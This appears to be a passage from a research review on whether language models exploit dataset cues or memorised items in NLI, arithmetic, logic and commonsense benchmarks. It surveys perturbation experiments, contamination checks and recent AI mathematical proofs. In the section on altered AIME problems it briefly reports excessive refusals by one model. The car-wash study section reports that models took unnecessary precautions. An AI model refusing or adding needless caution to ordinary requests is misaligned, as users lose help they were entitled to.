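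Picking from a list of options is a skill, not a cue shared by the training and test data. Learning the NLI format without such cues is harder, because so much of the labeled data comes from crowdworkers who followed similar instructions. If a developer turns MultiNLI's training pairs into instruction-tuning examples, a model trained on them learns both the task and how the crowdworkers wrote contradictions. Prompting that model with MultiNLI's test items is then much like the old in-distribution test, even if the model has never seen those items.

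Current models can learn a dataset's cues during training. OLMo 3's developers followed pretraining with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.0 billion tokens from FLAN's collection of instruction data and 1.1 billion from another instruction dataset. The developers removed evaluation data from the mix, which keeps the test items unseen, but the model would still learn the usual pairings of cue and answer from any NLI training pairs in the FLAN collection.

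Scores from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fit this explanation. OLMo 3 7B beat GPT-4o by 7 points on MultiNLI (88.8% against 81.5%) but trailed it by 20 points on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool earlier models. Given this reversal, the smaller model's lead on MultiNLI probably reflects familiarity with how the crowdworkers used the labels rather than a better understanding of entailment, though the choice of prompt may account for part of the difference.

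Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task training before comparing scores. Suitable training data can be hard to find, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced it with a method that needs only one labeled example. The method first trains the model on that example, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding answers that match the majority of the model's own answers. Before this training, specialized versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math beat the original by an average of 27 points on mathematics problems. Afterward the difference nearly vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger model, kept a clear lead.

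Both methods make the ranking fairer, but neither helps answer Linzen's question. If a model already tends to follow a cue, rewarding it for consistent answers will strengthen that tendency. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half, but any cues in one half would also be in the other.

### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight prompted language models and several fine-tuned models on sentences missing words that a reader needs. In one test, a program deleted every noun from the premise and the hypothesis. "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a". In an earlier study, people found many such sentences difficult or impossible to label.

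The researchers measured the share of its above-chance performance that a model retains,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on ordinary items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on altered ones, and $c$ the score from guessing. RoBERTa got 87.8% of ordinary MultiNLI items right and 72.8% of those without nouns. With three labels, guessing gets 33.3%, so

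$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} \approx 72$$

An $R$ of 100 would mean that deleting the nouns did not lower the model's score, and an $R$ of 0 would mean that the model did no better than guessing without them.

Language models needed a further correction, because damaged sentences push them toward a single answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items, up from 52%. Where a model's scores for each label were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the items and then chose the label with the highest remaining score. This removes a constant preference for one label without using the correct answers, and it raised DeepSeek's $R$ from 22 to 49.

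| System | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, $R$ without nouns | ANLI, ordinary | ANLI, $R$ without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
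| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Shuffling the words had a similar effect, with the four open models (the two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) keeping 32% to 52% on MultiNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI. The two versions of OLMo 3 had nearly the same $R$ on MultiNLI, so size made little difference.

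Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Its MultiNLI figure is within the range of the other models, but its ANLI figure is unusually high. Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task, which puts a margin of about 13 points on the MultiNLI figure, and the label correction wasn't possible. The paper says that every other system kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, but that isn't true of Mistral Large 3, which kept 36% and 23%, also without the correction. One reasoning model is too few to tell whether reasoning made the difference.

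Cues are only one possible reason why the two datasets differ. In the example about the dogs, a reader could still reasonably guess "contradiction" from the incomplete evidence of "running" and "sitting". ANLI may also depend more on specific facts. Deleting numbers reduced the open models' above-chance performance by 2% to 4% on MultiNLI, but by 29% to 35% on ANLI. If ANLI's questions are more often about who did what and when, deleting nouns should also reduce performance more on ANLI, whatever cues either dataset contains.

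### Checking for contamination

Memorization is another possible explanation. MultiNLI has been online for years, and a model that had memorized its items might recognize one even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in three ways.

In one test, Qwen had to supply a word that had been hidden in each item. On tasks with two sentences, it succeeded 43% to 70% of the time, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen succeeded 23% to 35% of the time, and about as often on ANLI as on MultiNLI.

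Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used similar tests on 513 MMLU questions and concluded that models had memorized most of them. Their baseline for the hidden-word test was about 0.002%, the success rate of picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary. But anyone who knows the subject can often guess a missing word, so a fair comparison needs text that the model can't have seen.

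Another check, Min-K%++, measures whether a model assigns the least predictable words in a text a higher probability than expected. For OLMo 3 32B, the scores most suggestive of earlier exposure came from the first two rounds of ANLI, whose passages are from Wikipedia.

This method is weak, though. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested it on OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They measured how often a method gives a text from the training data a higher score than a closely matched text that wasn't in it, where guessing would get 0.5. Min-K%++ averaged 0.56, and 0.51 on pretraining text. The best of the 18 methods they tested reached only 0.68. A negative result from Min-K%++ is therefore almost no evidence that a model hasn't seen the test data.

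The most direct check was to search OLMo 2's pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the test items. The search found matches for 21% of MultiNLI's premises, and for 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first and second rounds. It rarely found matches for long hypotheses from either dataset. If seeing text in pretraining made models robust, they should have done better on ANLI than on MultiNLI, but they did much worse.

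Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they hadn't, across four models, four sets of items and five kinds of damage. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level, in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four. On average, the damage reduced performance on the two groups by nearly the same amount.

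The search covered OLMo 2's pretraining data, because no index existed yet for OLMo 3. It didn't include the separate midtraining collection described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). This is a large gap, because developers add instruction data at that stage, making it the most likely place for rewritten benchmark items. The search would also have missed paraphrases. Nobody outside the companies can run such a search on the hosted models.

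### What the hypothesis gives away

If cues explain the retained performance, damage should lower accuracy less on items with a helpful cue than on others, unless it removes the cue. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called a MultiNLI item easy if a hypothesis-only classifier labeled it correctly, and hard if not.

For OLMo 3 32B, easy items lost 7.5 points less than hard ones when the nouns were deleted, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were left, which deletes small words such as "not", "no" and "never" that are among MultiNLI's strongest cues. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same reversal, and across the three models easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones.

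The other models didn't follow the pattern consistently. Deleting the nouns lowered GPT-4o's score by 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of what the cue explanation predicts. Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. So on MultiNLI itself, the evidence for shortcuts comes mainly from three open models.

### New items with old cues

To rule out memorized items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a test set that no model could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models that weren't part of the test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, the prompts contained the crowdworkers' instructions and real MultiNLI pairs as examples. For the cue-free style, the prompts prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

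Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items whose labels matched those answers. This left 168 MultiNLI-style items and 148 cue-free ones, plus 52 natural pairs made from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles. The main comparison is between the MultiNLI-style and cue-free items.

| Model | $R$ without nouns, MultiNLI style | $R$ without nouns, cue-free | $R$ with only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | $R$ with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
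|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Memorization of particular items can't explain either result. The easy-hard difference also appeared in every model, including those that hadn't shown it on MultiNLI. Without nouns, the models lost 11 to 28 fewer points on easy MultiNLI-style items than on hard ones, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight.

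The individual gaps are less certain than the overall pattern. With about 150 items in each style, the margin of error on one model's gap is roughly 17 points either way. Qwen's 25-point gap without nouns is clearly larger than that, but DeepSeek's 4-point gap could easily be chance. The agreement among eight models gives the pattern some support, but they all answered the same items, so an unrepresentative set of items could have skewed all their results.

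The two styles also differ in more than their cues. The cue-free hypotheses are longer and may put more of their meaning into nouns. The MultiNLI-style items have stronger cues than MultiNLI itself, so they probably exaggerate how much cues contribute in MultiNLI. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items right without the premise, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI. It got 41.9% of the cue-free items right, which is still above chance. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

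The MultiNLI-style items are "unseen" in the sense that the items themselves are new, but they repeat familiar pairings of cue and answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can use such pairings on new items, but not where they learned them. A model that had learned MultiNLI's whole training set during midtraining would behave the same way as one that had learned from ordinary prose to associate "never" with contradiction. A model can learn a shortcut from contaminated training data, although Talman and Chatzikyriakidis present shortcuts and memorization as rival explanations.

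High retention doesn't always come from shortcuts, either. Five of the models also answered biomedical yes/no questions from the BioASQ benchmark, where a classifier that saw only the question did no better than always giving the most common answer. With all the evidence removed, the models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the biology.

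### When the sentence is whole

A model that uses a cue when words are missing may not need it when the sentence is complete. Someone reading a torn letter might guess from the word "never" that the writer was refusing something, but wouldn't need to guess if the letter were intact. Elazar and colleagues give this as a reason not to measure a model's reliance on cues by deleting part of its input. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using the deleted part, or it may be responding oddly to an unfamiliar kind of text.

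Srikanth and Rudinger showed with edited SNLI pairs that even a fine-tuned model often overrides cues. They also edited 300 items from a related task, in which a model judges whether an added sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. In one item, the conclusion is that a man in a dim restaurant is eating, and the added sentence, that he is browsing a menu, makes this less likely. They rewrote the conclusion to reverse the correct answer but kept the added sentence, which contained the cues, unchanged. RoBERTa got about 75% of the edited items right, and a word-counting model got 24%.

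The new items give a rough idea of how much cues help when the sentences are undamaged. The eight models scored 98% to 100% in the MultiNLI style and 93% to 98% in the cue-free style. The difference for any one model was at most 5 points, and some of that may be because the cue-free hypotheses are longer. So these models can draw the inference without the best-known cues, at least on fairly easy items.

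Cues could matter more on MultiNLI, where models make more mistakes. Suppose a model would otherwise have to guess on a tenth of the items, and a cue gives the right label for 54% of those. Following the cue instead of guessing would add about two points to its score, enough to change its leaderboard rank but a small part of a score near 89%. To test whether a model relies on a cue, researchers have to keep the sentences whole and change a fact or a premise so that the cue points to the wrong answer.

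## How current models do when wording, facts or premises are changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have broken familiar associations while keeping the text readable, by rewriting arithmetic problems, inventing facts, renaming the rules of logic and removing the reason for a decision. The models tested date from 2023 to mid-2026, so the results are somewhat out of date for the best systems of December 2026.

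### Reworded arithmetic problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made this kind of test famous with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates and filled each 50 times with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models had limited ability to reason logically. In a harder version, adding one clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

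The evidence from the name and number changes was weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one question aren't 50 independent observations. They also noticed that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem,

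$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

so a problem with the numbers 5, 20 and 100 has a $\gamma$ of 4, and adding a zero to each number raises it to 7. Adjusting for $\gamma$ removed the significance in half of the eight cases. Some of the apparent failures to reason may therefore have been failures at harder arithmetic. But the original scores rest on only 100 questions, so a drop of two or three points could be real without reaching significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the version with added clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

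Newer models lose little when only names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. They also rewrote each problem's scenario, for example turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumor, but kept the calculation and the answer. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with its GSM8K score.

| Model | Paraphrased | New scenario | New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | New names, numbers and scenario |
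|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| o3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| Average of all 14 settings | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 8.3 |

The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues filtered the rewritten problems. They had three other models answer each problem, then discarded many of the problems on which all three agreed, since those were probably easy. With the strictest filter, the average relative drop reached about 28%. This filtering is a milder form of the adversarial filtering that Bowman and Dahl criticize, and it makes the test harder whether or not models depend on familiar scenarios.

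Some rewrites also added steps. In one version of a shopping problem, the customer spends all but $11 of $1,100. In another, prices are in cents and 1% of the money is left over, so a model has to convert units and calculate a percentage first. Models often got problems with such added steps wrong. That is a weakness in a system meant to do school mathematics, but it isn't clear that a familiar cue misled the models.

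*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. The stronger models mostly withstood rewording and reformatting, and only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the text included distracting material.

Models also lose accuracy when competition problems are altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. All the models handled substitutions of meaning relatively well, but changes to the layout of the text lowered accuracy far more. When the words ran vertically in a snaking pattern, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% and Qwen3's to nearly 1%. Averaged over the transformations, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, though the paper discusses Claude's drop as a problem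 of excessive refusals. A model that can't read the altered layout, or refuses to, hasn't necessarily misunderstood the problem.

### Sentence structure

HANS is the obvious test of whether current models still confuse the judge with the lawyer, but published scores for the newest reasoning models are hard to find. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with one billion parameters, where guessing would get 50%. Strengthening the parts of the network that handle certain grammatical dependencies raised the score to 54.9%. An average score doesn't show whether a model nearly always answers "entailment", as BERT did, and results from a model this small are poor evidence about models many times its size.

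Models can also use a question's grammar as a cue to its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact always appeared with its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y." The team then changed the wording or used the pattern from another type of fact, such as the genre of a book or film.

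| Prompt | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, with synonyms | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Same pattern, with antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same pattern, with random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, different pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another type of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the sentence pattern came from another type of fact, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. When antonyms changed the meaning of a prompt, the models answered as if it hadn't changed. Random words did stop them from answering this way, so Shaib and colleagues' opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", isn't typical of these results.

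The design probably exaggerates how much grammar matters elsewhere. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote every sentence as a vague association between X and Y, with no word such as "located" to show which relation they meant. Apart from X itself, the grammatical pattern was therefore the only clue to what was being asked, and a model that uses it has learned something useful about this training set. A fairer test of whether grammar overrides meaning would use sentences whose words already make the question clear.

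Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models, using instruction templates from FLAN, which was part of OLMo 3's midtraining data. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of tweets and NLI with SNLI pairs. For each item, they called the templates the model had answered correctly "in-domain" and the rest "cross-domain". They then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms.

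| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | NLI, in-domain | NLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These gaps are weak evidence of a grammatical shortcut, because the groups were chosen by whether the model had already succeeded. A model usually gets the same result on an item when a few words of the instruction change, so a gap would appear even if grammar played no part. There may also have been very few prompts, since GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on the tweets, across the four kinds of rewording, were 100%, 50%, 25% and 88%, which all match eighths rounded to the nearest percent. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data, and Shaib and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their results for GPT-4o and Llama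 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models.

### Real passages with invented facts

A model that answers a question about the Apollo program may be using the passage it was given or what it learned about the moon landings in training. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by taking the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. An AI agent drafted rules that kept each new passage coherent, and people checked them. For example, if the original passage counted nine injured and five dead as fourteen casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. Each original passage had 12 questions and ten invented versions.

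Changing the names and numbers in a passage changed the correct answer to some questions but not others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for six of the nine models. "Reasoning" covers arithmetic, dates and other inferences, and "lookup" means finding a stated fact.

| Model | Reasoning, answer should change | Reasoning, answer should stay | Lookup, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
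| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, reasoning | −8.1 | −3.2 | −9.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, no reasoning | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

On questions whose answers should have changed, all nine models scored significantly lower when reasoning about invented facts, with drops of 6.5 to 8.1 points. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. The losses therefore aren't only due to invented names making passages harder to read. However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, because a question whose answer stays the same after every replacement probably depends less on the details that were replaced.

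When a model failed a reasoning question about an invented passage, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so ignoring the passage and reciting from memory explains few of these errors. Memory may instead help models with the real passages. A model that misreads a date in an article about the Apollo program might still get the year right from memory, but it can't do that for an invented program. If so, the original scores overstated how well the models read, and critics make the same complaint about held-out tests.

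Models also lost points on lookup questions, which need almost no reasoning. Six of the nine drops were significant, so the effect isn't specific to reasoning.

More reasoning didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, lost 3.1 points overall at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort. The version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering beat the one that doesn't by 15.0 points on real passages and 12.6 on invented ones, so reasoning raised both scores without narrowing the gap.

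Over all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. That is still high, but its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%. Tighidet and colleagues also found that for three models, including Claude, accuracy was lower when about half the names and numbers were invented than when all of them were. Unlike a wholly invented passage, one that gives a real person an invented birthday contradicts what the model learned in training.

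### Logical rules with unfamiliar names

Replacing facts leaves the rules of inference alone. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, changed the rules themselves. They gave models a table defining a logical operator with a made-up name, and asked them to work out a chain of operations. "BLIF", for instance, gives "true" only when its first input is true and its second is false. To evaluate

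$$(\text{true BLIF false})\ \text{BLIF true}$$

a model has to work out that the part in parentheses is true, then that "true BLIF true" is false. This chain has a depth of 2. Another operator, "ZENT", was the familiar "exclusive or" (XOR) under a new name, which let the team separate an unfamiliar name from an unfamiliar rule.

| Model, chains of depth 5 | Familiar operators | New operators | XOR renamed |
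|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 96% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 87.5% | 96% |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and 2025, did about as well with new operators as with familiar ones. They can't have learned what a new operator such as "BLIF" means from their training data, so they must have applied its definition. Llama was 11 points worse on the new operators at depth 5 and 28 points worse at depths 8 and 9. It still scored at least 92% on renamed XOR, so its trouble came from the new rules rather than the new names.

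However, the models needed enough tokens to write out their steps. At depth 5, GPT-4o wrote an average of 343 tokens for each problem with a new operator and 141 for each one with a familiar operator. At depth 2 it often answered immediately, and its accuracy fell to 69% on new operators and 81% on familiar ones. It answered every depth-2 XOR problem with a single word and got 62% right. At depth 3, where it wrote out its steps, its accuracy rose to about 98%. When Rao and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, accuracy on new operators appeared to fall by 30 to 54 points because the models ran out of tokens before they finished. A researcher who hadn't noticed the limit could have concluded that language models can't reason with unfamiliar rules.

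Final answers could also be wrong when the reasoning was correct. Claude made 31 errors at depth 7, and in every one it worked out each step correctly and then stated the wrong answer. Claude got all 31 right when it was given the same written steps in a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced. So the errors didn't come from failing to understand the operator, although a user would still have received a wrong answer.

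The operators came with complete definitions, which people rarely give in ordinary language. Someone asking for advice usually leaves out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

### Conditions that nobody states

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The models seemed to treat the question like one about a trip to a café, where a short distance is a good reason to walk.

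Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that answering "drive" isn't good evidence of understanding either. A model could give that answer because it noticed that the car has to come along, or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. For a pair to qualify, human raters had to prefer opposite actions in the two versions. Like a contrast set, a pair shows whether the model's answer changes when it should.

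Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the more demanding action (such as driving) when the hidden condition applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses that action when the condition has been removed. Its selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

which is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit and 0 for one that ignores it. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity |
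|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions where the condition applied, answering all of them correctly. It ranked fourth when scoring also included the question in each pair where the condition no longer applied, because it took unnecessary precautions. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a condition that did apply.

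Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but the comparison favors the raters because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. For the top four models in the table, the raters' figure is also within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly worse.

Questions like the original one remain difficult. The models chose the right action only 73% of the time when something had to be physically present at the destination, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model gave the correct answer, "drive", 46% of the time.

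A separate experiment with seven open models shows how distance and the hidden condition combine. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and recorded how strongly each model preferred walking,

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

for both the car wash and a coffee shop. If a model had fully taken in that the car must be there, $s$ would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. Instead, its curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop's but was lower by a roughly constant amount, so $s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$. Six models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

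The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always said "drive" for the car wash, but its curve there also followed the distance. It had only a slight preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away ($s = 0.9$), and changing the destination to a car wash lowered the score by about 2.5, to roughly $-1.6$. On a test with only the car-wash question, it would have appeared to understand the condition.

Prompting hardly helped. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 in selectivity for DeepSeek R1. The prompt that asked for a list of the conditions needed to reach the goal made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective, because the model became more cautious about everything.

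### Premises contrary to fact

Some questions change a premise about the whole world, for example by asking what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Current models do well on these questions when there is a definite answer. In *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), six models scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, a set of short questions with imaginary premises, and between 77% and 86% on CounterBench, which uses formal problems about cause and effect.

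Their own benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions that require longer explanations. The questions cover science, history and society, and come from sites such as the webcomic series *xkcd What If* and forums about alternate history. No answer key is possible, so GPT-5.4 grades each response in two ways. It breaks the response into a chain of causes and effects and checks whether the text clearly supports each link. It also scores the response from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the response keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two grades on a 100-point scale.

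| Model | WhatIfBench | IfQA | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 91.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 93.0% | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 89.7% | 80.0% |

The most relevant error was slipping back into assumptions about the real world. Among responses that scored below 60, this error appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the other models'. Missing steps were more common, appearing in 49% to 70%. A typical weak response therefore gave plausible consequences without explaining how the changed premise would lead to them.

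GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 doesn't mean that it reasons correctly about two thirds of imaginary worlds. The grading is strict, and Wang and colleagues report no scores for essays written by people, who also skip steps. The prompt asked models to answer "carefully and directly" and didn't tell them that a grader would check every link. But asking GPT-5.5 to reason about causes raised its score by only 2.6 points, so the prompt's wording probably explains little of the shortfall.

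The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same responses and ranked the six models in the same order, but its scores differed from the original ones by 0.6 points on average. Human graders' scores were also close to the automatic ones.

### Problems without an answer key

These tests are all designed to find failures. The strongest counterevidence comes from mathematics, where AI has recently solved open problems. A model can't have memorized the proof of an open problem, and it can't find one by exploiting patterns that crowdworkers leave in test questions. It might guess that a conjecture is true, but proof-checking software accepts only a complete argument.

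On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

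De Toffoli and Duede list several other AI successes from 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, though mathematicians dispute how much of the credit belongs to AI. In October, the company released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to other long-standing questions.

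These results rule out the broad claim that language models only repeat associations from their training data. A system that relied on shallow cues could not produce millions of correct steps toward a result nobody had reached, even with a checker to reject its mistakes. The results are also consistent with the operator experiment, in which much weaker models applied rules they had never seen.

Some critics object that the proofs give people no insight. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to be intelligible to people and help them understand. Their argument is about what mathematicians gain from a proof, not whether the system that found it can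 reason. It also doesn't apply to every AI proof. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that experts have unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement.

Mathematical success is weaker evidence of consistency, because a system needs to find a valid proof only once. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a checker rejects every failure, its chance of finding at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one attempt and has no checker. A model that answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right ($0.99^{100}$), assuming its errors are independent.

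Formal mathematics also states its conditions. Lean rejects a proof that relies on an unstated assumption, whereas the car-wash question depends on one. Skill at using stated definitions may not fully carry over to noticing unstated assumptions.

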